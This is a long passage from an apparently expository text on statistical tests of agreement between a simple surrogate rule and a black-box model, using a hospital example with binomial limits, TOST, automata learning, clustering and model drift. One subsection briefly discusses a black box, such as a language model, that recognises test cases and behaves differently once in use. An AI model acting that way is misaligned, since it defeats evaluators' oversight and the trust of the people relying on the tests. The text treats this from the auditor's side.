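$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} = 0.03 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2000}} \approx 0.069$$

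or 6.9%. The same 30 disagreements therefore meet the 5% margin by the exact method and miss it by Hoeffding's.

Both limits are valid, but Hoeffding's is looser. It holds for the average of any independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the greatest possible variation, which for yes-or-no data occurs at a rate of 50%. Rare events vary much less. The standard deviation of a single case is 0.5 at a rate of 50%, but only about 0.2 at 4%. Hoeffding's formula also replaces the exact probability of a low count with a simple upper bound, which adds more slack. The gap is widest when disagreements are rare:

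| Disagreements | Exact upper limit | Hoeffding upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| 30 in 1,000 | 4.05% | 6.9% |
| 300 in 10,000 | 3.3% | 4.2% |

If the models disagree on 3% of cases, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 3,750 patients to bring the upper limit on the disagreement rate below the 5% margin. With the exact binomial method, 400 patients are enough, since 12 disagreements among them give a limit of 4.8%. The exact limit is never higher than Hoeffding's, so the hospital should use the exact method for yes-or-no answers. Hoeffding's inequality is useful for quantities that the binomial formula does not cover, such as the average size of the gap between two risk scores.

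### Two one-sided tests for scores

When models give scores, the usual equivalence test is a pair of one-sided tests, known as TOST. Suppose the rule gave each patient a risk between 0 and 1, as the black box might. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference between the two risks, and $m$ the margin. The rule's scores could be too low or too high on average, so there are two null hypotheses, $\Delta \le -m$ and $\Delta \ge m$. The hospital claims equivalence only if it rejects both, each at the 5% level. The test statistics are

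$$T_- = \frac{\hat\Delta + m}{SE}, \qquad T_+ = \frac{\hat\Delta - m}{SE}$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the average difference in the sample and $SE$ is its standard error, which measures how much that average would typically vary from one sample to another. A large positive $T_-$ is evidence that $\Delta$ is above $-m$, and a large negative $T_+$ is evidence that it is below $m$. The p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two.

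Suppose the average difference among the 1,000 patients is 0.004, individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.08, and the margin is 0.01. The standard error is $0.08/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.0025. That makes $T_-$ about 5.5 and $T_+$ about −2.4, and the larger p-value is about 0.009. The hospital can conclude that the average risks are equivalent.

Knopov and Shvai prove that TOST succeeds exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin, so checking the interval is enough. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end. For the hospital, the interval runs from about −0.0002 to 0.008, which is inside the margin of −0.01 to 0.01.

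Two models can be measurably different and still equivalent in this sense. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares ratings of two AI systems on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25. The 90% interval for the difference is 0.002 to 0.229. This interval excludes zero, which suggests a small real difference, but it lies entirely within the margin. With a margin of 0.2, the test would not have shown equivalence, so researchers have to fix the margin before they see the data.

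In TOST on an average difference, as in McNemar's test, differences in opposite directions cancel out. The hospital's average difference is only 0.004, but if the individual differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, about one patient in twenty gets risks more than 0.15 apart. To claim that the models agree patient by patient, the hospital has to test the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction. In this example that is about 0.064, far outside a margin of 0.01. A single one-sided test is enough because a smaller gap always means closer agreement.

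### How many cases are enough if none disagree?

Suppose the hospital finds no disagreements at all. It still can't conclude that there are none to find, but it can put a limit on the rate. If the true disagreement rate is at least $\varepsilon$, each random case has a probability of at most $1-\varepsilon$ of being a match. The probability that all $n$ cases match is then at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

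To keep this below $\delta$, the hospital needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

At 95% confidence, $\ln 20$ is about 3, so $n$ is about 300 for a 1% limit and about 3,000 for a 0.1% limit. The formula does not depend on the size or complexity of the black box, so 300 random cases without a disagreement support the same conclusion about a ten-line program as about a network with a billion parameters.

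The formula applies to a surrogate that the builder has fixed in advance. Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, give the sample sizes for a builder who uses the same cases to choose the surrogate. With $|E|$ candidates, at least one of which matches the black box perfectly, the builder needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(|E|/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

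The extra term accounts for the chance that one of many bad candidates matches every case by luck. With a million candidate rules, the number of cases required for 1% at 95% confidence rises from 300 to about 1,700. If no candidate is a perfect match, it rises to $2\ln(2|E|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, or about 350,000. Torfah and colleagues point out that even this guarantees only that the chosen surrogate is nearly the best of the candidates, and the best may still match the black box poorly.

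### Learning a simple machine by random checks

The zero-disagreement test has a long history in automata learning. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it stops in. For example, an automaton with two states can accept exactly those strings of 0s and 1s that end in 0.

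In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that reconstructs an unknown automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query is a string, and the answer is whether the automaton accepts it. An equivalence query is a candidate automaton, and the answer is either that the candidate is correct or a counterexample, a string on which it is wrong.

Running the black box can answer a membership query but not an equivalence query, because there are infinitely many strings to try. Angluin replaced the equivalence query with a random check that draws some strings, runs both models on them, and accepts the candidate if the models agree on every string. If they disagree on a string, L* uses that string to correct the candidate, and the check begins again.

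Each new round is another chance to accept a bad candidate by luck, so the rounds have to share the permitted failure probability $\delta$. One solution is to allow $\delta/2$ in the first round, $\delta/4$ in the second, and $\delta/2^k$ in round $k$, which can never add up to more than $\delta$. Putting $\delta/2^k$ into the sample-size formula gives

$$n_k \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + k\ln 2\right)$$

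which is the form in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023). For 1% at 95% confidence, the first round needs 369 strings and each later round about 69 more than the one before. The tenth needs 993, and all ten together need about 6,800. In the 2023 paper, the number of rounds can grow with the number of states, so the total can grow with its square.

In the late 2010s, researchers used L* to extract automata from recurrent neural networks, which also read a sequence one symbol at a time. In *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, Mayr and Yovine (2018) used a probabilistic version of L* to build an approximately correct automaton. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) avoided random checks because these can take a long time to find a disagreement between two similar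 models. They compared the candidate with a second simplified model, built from the network's internal states, and ran the network on strings where the two simplified models differed. This method found mistakes in networks that had scored 100% on both their training and test data. But Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that when the two simplified models agree, the network may still differ from both.

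Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the automaton to look for faults in the network. They checked each candidate automaton against a requirement, such as that every opening tag in a document must have a matching closing tag. When a candidate accepted a string that broke the requirement, they ran the network on the same string. If the network also accepted it, they had found a real fault, even if the automaton's overall fidelity was poor. If the network rejected it, they used the string as a counterexample to improve the automaton. This method found faults faster than random testing, and loops in the automaton often revealed whole families of faults.

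They set the size of their random test with Hoeffding's inequality, which is looser than necessary because the test stops at the first violation and passes only if there are none. Their published formula also swaps its two parameters. Once corrected, it requires about 18,400 strings to show with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most 1%, while the zero-disagreement formula requires 300.

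Later work extends these methods. Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025), in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, learn from parsers, the parts of programs that read structured input. Many parsers indicate whether a rejected string is the beginning of a valid one, and an algorithm that uses this information needs fewer queries than L*. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a restricted form of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, by an automaton with numerical weights. It also includes a black-box procedure for testing whether two such automata are identical.

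### Certifying the region around one input

The tests so far concern how often two models disagree. For a local surrogate, another question is how far from its starting point it stays reliable. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest box around an input in which fidelity never falls below a threshold. They define fidelity at a point as 1 minus the gap between the two models' scores, and use a threshold of 0.75 in their main experiments.

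Their algorithm tests one box at a time by sampling points in it, running both models on them, and looking for a point where fidelity is too low. If it finds one, it tries a smaller box. Otherwise, it tries a larger one and samples only the newly added part. After a set number of attempts, it returns the largest box that passed. The simplest version samples evenly. A more elaborate version starts from several random centres and then concentrates on those with the lowest fidelity nearby, which helps when inputs have thousands of dimensions.

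The guarantee rests on the same reasoning as the zero-disagreement formula. Let $F$ be the share of the sampled region where fidelity is within $\varepsilon$ of its lowest value in the box. The probability that $Q$ random points all miss that share is

$$(1-F)^Q \le e^{-QF}$$

With enough points, the lowest fidelity in the sample is therefore probably close to the true lowest. But the number of points needed depends on $F$, which nobody knows in advance. If the bad points make up a millionth of the region, it takes about three million queries to have 95% confidence of sampling at least one. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate $F$ from the fidelities they have already sampled, so their estimate can also leave out a small pocket of bad points that the sampling missed.

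They showed the effect in an experiment on an artificial model whose right answer they knew. In ten dimensions, the true box extends 0.1 from its centre in each direction. With only ten queries per box, the adaptive version returned an average of 0.142, which is too large. The worst points lie in corners of the box, where random points seldom land. With 10,000 queries, the average was 0.1. In 1,000 dimensions, all three versions of the method came within about 10% of the right answer with 10,000 queries.

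The method can also compare explanations. On real data, LIME's explanations typically held over much larger boxes than those of SHAP, another popular local method. A larger box means only that an explanation applies to more inputs, some of which may be impossible in practice.

Knowing something about the black box can make sampling unnecessary. Suppose its score can change by at most $l$ for each unit of distance, the surrogate is linear with weights $\alpha$, and the two match exactly at the starting point. The gap between them can then grow by at most $\lVert\alpha\rVert + l$ per unit, where $\lVert\alpha\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. With a fidelity threshold of $\theta$, every point within a distance of

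$$\frac{1-\theta}{\lVert\alpha\rVert + l}$$

is safe. This guarantee is certain, but a customer who can only run the black box usually has no way to find out $l$.

### Proving that two models are identical

An exact check covers every possible input and leaves no probability of error. Its difficulty depends on the models, and Vidal and Ferry note that it is quick for two decision trees. Each branch of a tree ends in a leaf, which gives one answer for a box-shaped region of inputs. The check only has to compare each leaf of one tree with each leaf of the other, looking for a pair whose regions overlap but whose answers differ. If each tree has 1,000 leaves, there are only a million pairs to compare.

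Many black boxes are ensembles, which combine the votes of many trees. Each input falls into one leaf of every tree, so the number of leaf combinations can multiply with each added tree. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have about $10^{90}$ combinations, though many are empty. Vidal and Schiffer showed in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in its size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

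The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any set of yes-or-no answers satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition requires at least one of three specified answers. It turns a problem with $k$ conditions into an ensemble of $k$ small trees, each of which votes "flag" when its condition holds, and $k-1$ trees that always vote "don't flag". A majority votes "flag" only when all $k$ conditions hold, so the ensemble is identical to a rule that never flags anyone exactly when the problem has no solution. An exact check can therefore be NP-hard even for a surrogate this simple.

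A looser question can be much easier to answer. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) considers testers that must reject a network only if no small change to its description would bring it close to the desired function. For simple neural networks and functions that almost always give the same answer, the number of queries the tester needs does not depend on the size of the network. The paper also shows that this result fails in a natural generalisation where the tester does not know how likely each input is.

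NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and exact methods succeed on some real ensembles. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) removes trees from an ensemble without changing any of its answers. A solver searches all possible inputs for one on which the smaller and original ensembles differ. If it finds one, the algorithm adjusts the smaller ensemble and repeats the search until the solver proves that no such input exists. The procedure resembles L*, but here a solver with full access to both models answers the equivalence queries correctly.

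*Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) notes that even for a single tree, finding the simplest tree that makes the same decisions is NP-hard, and that one existing method for identifying equivalent trees is suitable only for shallow ones.

Other recent methods prove agreement on only part of the input space. Vidal and Ferry describe work by Yajima and Matsui (2026), who require identical answers only within a region of inputs that resemble the data, calibrated to contain a chosen share of the data. Akkerman and colleagues (2026) also leave out inputs on which the original ensemble is not confident. This lets them remove more trees, but a hospital relying on such a proof would still have to estimate how many of its patients fall outside the region.

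## When is such a test valid?

The exact binomial method gave the hospital an upper limit of 4.05% on the disagreement rate, based on 30 disagreements among 1,000 patients. The method assumes that every comparison has the same chance of a disagreement, that none affects another, and that nobody chose which ones to count. The formula returns 4.05% even if these assumptions are false, so the hospital has to check them by examining how people collected the data.

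### A held-out sample

A table that lists the black box's answer for each of the 1,000 patients would match it on all of them but give no answer for anyone else. Any surrogate fitted to a sample also reflects some of that sample's chance patterns, so its agreement with the black box on that sample overstates its agreement elsewhere. Measuring agreement on a held-out sample removes this bias. If the hospital skips this step, it will see agreement drop on new patients.

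A sample can also stop being held out if it is used to revise the rule. Suppose the doctor studies the 30 disagreements, rewords a question to fix ten of them, and runs the new rule on the same patients. It now disagrees on 20, but the rule was changed to fit those patients, so the hospital needs to test it on new ones. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, took this precaution when building tests for changes in language models' behaviour. A preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour, and Kaplan kept the two with the clearest shifts. Those two may have stood out partly by chance, so Kaplan wrote new questions for both and reported only the results from the new questions.

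### A margin fixed in advance

If the hospital chooses its margin after seeing the 4.05% limit, passing the test is no evidence that the disagreement is negligible, because the hospital can always choose a margin above the limit. It could announce 4.5% here, or 7% if the limit had been 6%. The limit is still valid, because its calculation does not involve the margin. If the margin is just above the limit, with no practical reason for it and no dated record, readers can ignore it and ask whether they would tolerate 4.05% disagreement.

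The hospital should also fix the sample size in advance. If it checks the result after every 100 patients and stops as soon as the limit falls below 5%, it gets up to ten chances to pass by luck. To check repeatedly, it has to divide the permitted failure probability among the checks, as Angluin's random checks do among their rounds.

### Correcting for selection

Suppose the doctors wrote 20 rules, tried them all on the same 1,000 patients and kept the one with the fewest disagreements, which was 30. The patients played no part in writing the rules, but they did help to choose the winner. If all 20 rules really had a disagreement rate of 5%, each would have up to a 5% chance of passing. If their luck were independent, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as

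$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted failure probability by the number of candidates, here 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Using 0.0025 in the exact binomial formula raises the upper limit to about 4.85%. The rule still meets the 5% margin, but would just miss it with 40 candidates. The correction works however the candidates are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. It is stricter than necessary when the candidates are similar, as rules written to imitate the same black box often are.

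*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers Holm's procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on. For the best of 20 candidates, this gives the same result as Bonferroni. The library corrects for every comparison the user ran, including any the user might prefer not to report. The hospital likewise has to count the rules it abandoned. An outsider who sees only the winning rule cannot tell whether the doctors tried one rule or 200. The simplest solution is to choose the rule on one sample and test it once on another. If the winner again disagrees on 30 of 1,000 patients, the limit returns to 4.05%.

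### Independent cases

The 1,000 records might come from only 100 patients, with ten records each. If the models disagree on one of a patient's records because of something lasting, such as a chronic lung disease, they will probably disagree on others. The ten records then contain less information than ten separate patients would. The usual correction is to calculate an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

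where $m$ is the number of records per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between disagreements on two records from the same patient. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 1,000 records count as 1,000/5.5, or about 182 independent cases. (A correlation this strong means that once the models disagree on one record, the chance that they disagree on another from the same patient is about 51%.) A 3% disagreement rate in 182 cases gives an upper limit of about 6%, so the rule fails the 5% margin.

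*Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters when the correlation is very high. In the hospital the clusters are the patients, so the 1,000 records would count as only 100 cases, and the limit would be 7.6%. Modest correlations matter too. *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* describes a trial of ways to place electrodes, with about ten electrodes per patient and an estimated correlation of 0.2. Correcting for that correlation raised the number of electrodes needed in each group from 32 to 90.

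The hospital does not have to guess the correlation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which measure the effect from the data. Let $d_{i,c}$ be 1 if the models disagree on record $i$ of patient $c$ and 0 if they agree, and let $\bar d$ be the overall disagreement rate. The clustered standard error is then

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (d_{i,c}-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

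The formula adds up each patient's deviations from the average, then squares each sum. If the disagreements are scattered across patients, positive and negative deviations largely cancel within each patient. If a few patients account for most of the disagreements, the sums for those patients are large, and so is the standard error.

Miller applied the method to tests of language models. One test had 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, and its clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Grouping does not always matter much, since the correction was only 10% in another test with several questions per passage. The hospital can quickly check for grouping by listing its disagreements by patient, ward and date, where thirty disagreements from three patients, for example, would be a warning sign.

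### Inputs from the population of use

A random sample supports conclusions only about the population it came from. Even a change in the mix of patients can raise the disagreement rate. The models disagree on 37.5% of the patients whom the black box flags and 1.6% of the rest. At a hospital where it flagged 20% of patients instead of 4%, the same two rates would give an overall disagreement rate of about 8.8%. A hospital that knows its mix can recalculate the rate this way, but not for kinds of patients missing from the sample.

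The main evidence on unfamiliar inputs comes from Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on sequences of correctly matched brackets, such as ([]){}. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Each transformer had to predict a closing bracket at least ten positions after its opening bracket, so it had to track which brackets were still open.

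At each position, a transformer's attention layers score the earlier positions for relevance by comparing lists of numbers called keys and queries. They then draw most of their information from the positions with high scores. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second of the network's two attention layers in three ways. Singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps only the few directions in which the keys and queries vary most. Clustering replaces each key or query with the centre of the nearest group of similar ones. One-hot attention gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position. The researchers fitted the first two methods to 1,000 training sequences, while the third uses no data.

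| Test sequences | Original network's accuracy | Match after SVD or clustering | Match with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures, different bracket types | Perfect | Close (nearly 100% for SVD with four dimensions) | Close |
| New structures, familiar depth | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse | Close |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Clearly worse | Worse, and the simplified network is slightly more accurate |

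With SVD, a simplified network that kept four of the 32 dimensions agreed nearly perfectly with the original on familiar structures. But it made many mistakes on new structures that the original handled almost perfectly, so someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated the original. When the simplification was one-hot attention and the test was deeper nesting, they would have slightly overestimated it.

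Friedman and colleagues traced the mistakes to details that the simplification had removed. The simplified keys and queries captured the parity of a bracket's depth (whether it was odd or even) more accurately than the exact depth, so the network often attended to a bracket an even number of positions from the right one. Parity was usually enough for familiar sequences.

A similar pattern appeared in larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. The networks were trained on Java functions, and one attention component was simplified at a time. Agreement was consistently higher on new Java code than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. For words that had already appeared in the same function, simplifying one particular component reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. But a change in the population does not always reduce fidelity. Agreement did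 not visibly drop on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code has other clues to the right bracket.

These networks were small, and the simplified versions kept most of the original mechanism. A three-question rule keeps none of it, so the hospital has even less reason to expect the rule to keep agreeing with the black box on unfamiliar patients. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might narrow some of the gaps.

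A surrogate's agreement with a model on familiar inputs may show little about which rule the model follows. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules always gave the same answer on the training data: accept a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or accept it if the brackets nest properly. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind, so a surrogate that only counts brackets would agree with each network on at least 99% of them.

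Li and colleagues then used strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but do not nest. Some networks accepted nearly all of these strings, while others rejected most of them. A third group used a cruder rule based on the first bracket, which they did not follow on familiar strings. The counting surrogate would match the first group very closely but fail badly on the second, and a customer who sees only outputs could not tell which group a network belonged to from any number of familiar strings. Inspecting the networks' attention on familiar strings helped predict their behaviour, but such a customer cannot do this.

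In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) tested a linear surrogate that imitated a neural network's predictions of Californian house prices. Both models were built on data from the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's $R^2$ against the network was about 0.65 in that range and in the top 10%, but 0.289 in the bottom 10%. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network's more curved response to low incomes. $R^2$ also falls when the network's predictions vary less, so the drop alone does not show that the two models' predictions moved further apart.

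Similar failures occur in language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied circuits, small subsets of a model's components that reproduce its behaviour on a task. They made several variants of each task by changing features such as the wording or the number of items. Only 43 of 136 pairs of variants had circuits that worked on each other's variant. In one task, the model had to recall which object was in a given box. A circuit found with questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on such questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

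One response is to test surrogates on deliberately changed inputs, as *Position* (2026) recommends, choosing changes that break the shortcuts a surrogate might rely on. Another is to look for circuits that change less between populations, as *Certified Circuits* (2026) does for image classifiers. The hospital can also keep running the rule alongside the black box on new patients. A rising disagreement rate would show that the original result no longer applies. This check takes little effort because measuring fidelity does not require knowing the patients' outcomes.

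### Rare inputs

Even a sample from the right population provides little evidence about rare events. Suppose the black box gives one patient in 100,000 a dangerous answer that the rule would not give. By the zero-disagreement formula, the hospital would need about 300,000 random patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. Its sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of containing one. If a chain of hospitals used the black box for a million patients, it should expect about ten of these dangerous answers.

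Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that do not occur in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a drug may still cause a side effect that was absent from its trial. The same formula gives an upper limit on the side effect's rate, for subgroups as well as for the whole trial. If ten of the hospital's 1,000 patients had sepsis and the models agreed on all ten, the exact upper limit on the disagreement rate for sepsis patients would still be 26%. A better test would use several hundred sepsis cases from past records, because collecting that many through random sampling would take far longer.

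This approach requires knowing which rare cases to look for. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to extrapolate instead. They note that safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day. Their method estimates the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer, which may be above zero even if the model usually refuses. It then fits a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extends the curve to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method can still fail if the worst queries are unlike anything in the sample.

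Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One of their methods breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in 100,000 can be split into five steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the step before, which is common enough to estimate. But the method works on the network's internal activity, and they tested it only on transformers with up to four layers. A rival method was often less accurate but tended to overestimate, which may be preferable when missing a danger is worse than a false alarm.

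### A black box that does not change

The result applies to the model that the hospital tested, and a supplier can replace that model without changing its name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that an online AI service includes, besides the model, instructions, filters, search tools and hardware, any of which may change. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o agree with its users unusually readily, then reversed it within four days. The model had the same name throughout.

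Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of the label OpenAI attaches to responses to identify the system's configuration. Over two months, none of the six model names they followed had a stable enough label, including dated versions that are meant to stay fixed. When the label changes, customers cannot be sure they are using the system that someone tested, although a new label does not prove that the answers changed.

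Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes in the outputs of online model services. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" to 189 services and recorded the probabilities each gave to possible next words or word fragments. In just over four months they found 37 likely changes, affecting 29 services. The method can detect very small changes, but it cannot show whether a change came from a new model or from new hardware or software, or whether it matters for a particular use.

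A small average change can also hide a large change in one area. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's bias halved between June and August while another stayed the same, even though the researchers requested the same fixed version both times.

After an update, the hospital can compare the new black box with the old one's stored answers. *RADE* (2026) proposes this kind of check for AI systems, using the disagreement rate between consecutive versions. The comparison can also show how much of the earlier result survives. If the rule $g$ differs from the new black box $h'$ on a patient, then either $g$ differs from the old black box $h$ or $h$ differs from $h'$, so

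$$P(g \ne h') \le P(g \ne h) + P(h \ne h')$$

If the hospital shows that the update changed at most 0.5% of answers, the rule disagrees with the new black box on at most 4.55% of patients. If the update might have changed 1%, the limit is 5.05% and the hospital has to test the rule again. The limit on the update's changes and the earlier limit on the rule's disagreement with the old black box each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined claim has 90% confidence. The hospital also has to compare the old and new black boxes on a random sample of the same population, because a collection of difficult cases would not give the right rate.

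### Outputs that vary from run to run

Some black boxes give different answers to the same input. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the models' word probabilities also fluctuate, because the provider processes each request together with others and may send it to different hardware. Comparing the rule with the black box only once per patient therefore cannot separate how well the rule imitates the black box from how consistent the black box is.

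The hospital can separate these by first comparing the black box with itself. Kaplan calls this a null test, and cites an earlier study in which two language models disagreed with themselves on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. Self-disagreement limits how well any fixed rule can do. If the black box flags a patient with probability $q$, two runs give different answers with probability $2q(1-q)$. The best fixed rule always gives the more common answer and is wrong with probability $\min(q, 1-q)$, which satisfies

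$$q(1-q) \;\le\; \min(q,1-q) \;\le\; 2q(1-q)$$

The lowest disagreement rate any rule can achieve is therefore between half the black box's self-disagreement rate and all of it. If two runs of a yes-or-no black box gave different answers for 7% of patients, even the best rule would disagree with it on 3.5% to 7% of patients, and a 5% margin might be impossible to meet.

Repeated runs make the estimate more precise, though with diminishing returns. With $K$ answers to each of $n$ questions, Miller gives the variance of the average score as

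$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ measures how much the questions differ from each other and $\sigma_i^2$ how much the answers to question $i$ vary. More answers shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

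The hospital should first calculate the share of runs on which the models disagree for each patient, and then average these shares over patients. Treating ten runs on each of 1,000 patients as 10,000 independent cases would repeat the clustering mistake. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, just to make a test less noisy. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour, so the result might not apply at the temperature people use.

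### Tests that the black box can recognise

All these calculations assume that the black box responds to a test case as it would to the same case in use. If it can detect that it is being tested, it may match the rule on every test case and behave differently afterwards. More test cases do not help, because they all come from the situation in which it matches the rule. Kaplan notes that such a difference can be deliberate or a side effect of training, and that it can defeat any test that relies only on behaviour. Kaplan checked whether the most test-like questions gave different results and found that they did not, but says this cannot rule the problem out.

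People can create the same problem. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a supplier that changes its system and then tunes the new version to give the old answers to the questions an auditor is likely to ask.

The hospital can protect itself by recording the black box's answers for real patients during normal work and later running the three-question rule on the same records, because nothing marks those patients as test cases. An outside auditor who has to send in special test questions lacks this protection.

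## What does close agreement say about the complex model's accuracy?

The hospital has compared the black box with the three-question rule, but not with what the patients really needed. Agreement still limits how much the two models can differ in accuracy. If the black box is wrong about a patient, then either the rule gives the same wrong answer or the two models disagree. Writing $y$ for the right answer,

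$$P(h \ne y) \le P(g \ne y) + P(g \ne h)$$

The same argument works with the models swapped, so

$$|P(h \ne y) - P(g \ne y)| \le P(g \ne h)$$

The error rates of the simple model and the black box differ by at most the rate at which the two disagree, however the models work inside. If the simple model is wrong about 4% of patients and the two models disagree about 3%, the black box's error rate is between 1% and 7%.

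That range is wider than it sounds. The black box flags 40 patients, so at a 1% error rate it would find 40 of the 50 urgent patients, but at 7% it would find only 10. Replacing the simple model with a rule that never flags anyone would give a range almost as narrow, from 1% to 9%, because the rule is wrong about 5% of patients and disagrees with the black box on 4%.

A similar limit applies to scores. The root-mean-square (RMS) error is the square root of the average squared error. The RMS errors of two models can differ by at most the RMS gap between their scores, so if the average squared gap is 0.01, their RMS errors can differ by at most 0.1.

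To use either limit, the hospital has to know how accurate the surrogate is. If it has the right answers for its own 1,000 patients, it can count the black box's mistakes directly. The limits are more useful when evidence about the surrogate comes from elsewhere, such as a large trial that ended before anyone built the black box. The trial's patients have to resemble the hospital's, because the limits hold only when both error rates and the disagreement rate refer to the same population.

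### What an average allows in a small group

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients have kidney disease. All 30 disagreements could be among them, which would be a disagreement rate of 60% in that group. In general, for a group $A$,

$$P(g \ne h \mid A) \le \frac{P(g \ne h)}{P(A)}$$

because the disagreements inside the group can't outnumber the disagreements in the whole population.

| Group's share of patients | Highest possible disagreement, if 3% overall | If 4.05% overall |
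|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 8.1% |
| 20% | 15% | 20.3% |
| 10% | 30% | 40.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 81% |
| 3% or less | 100% | 100% |

The last column uses the hospital's upper confidence limit. If the rule is wrong about 10% of the patients with kidney disease and the black box disagrees with it on 60% of them, the black box could be wrong about as many as 70%. Its error rate over all patients would still be 7%.

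This is the worst case for someone who knows only the overall rate. The hospital can do better by looking up which patients the models disagree on, though this helps only with groups that someone thinks to check.

### Inheriting a guarantee from a simpler network

Inferring a complex model's accuracy from a simple model's is most useful when the simple model's accuracy is easier to establish. In learning theory, for example, a generalisation bound is a limit on a model's error rate on new cases, calculated from its training data and a measure of its complexity. Complexity matters because a very flexible model can do well on its training data by memorising it.

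For large neural networks, the standard bounds on the difference between training and test error are useless because they can far exceed 1, the highest possible error rate. In *Generalization bounds via distillation*, Hsu, Ji and colleagues (2021) trained networks that misclassified only 0.8% of new handwritten digits and 6.7% of new small photographs. The difference between training and test error was about 0.1, but standard methods could guarantee only that it was below about $10^{15}$.

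Hsu and colleagues then distilled each network into a simpler one. They started with a copy of the network and simplified it while keeping its outputs close to the original's, doubling the weight on simplicity each round. The outputs hardly changed, but the bounds fell by a factor of roughly $10^{10}$. The paper proves that the simpler network's bound can carry over to the original.

The proof starts from a version of the basic bound for probabilities. Let $p_f(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ be the lists of probabilities that the complex and simple networks give to the possible labels. Then

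$$P(f \text{ is wrong}) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert p_f(X) - p_g(X)\rVert_1 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[1 - p_g(X)_Y\right]$$

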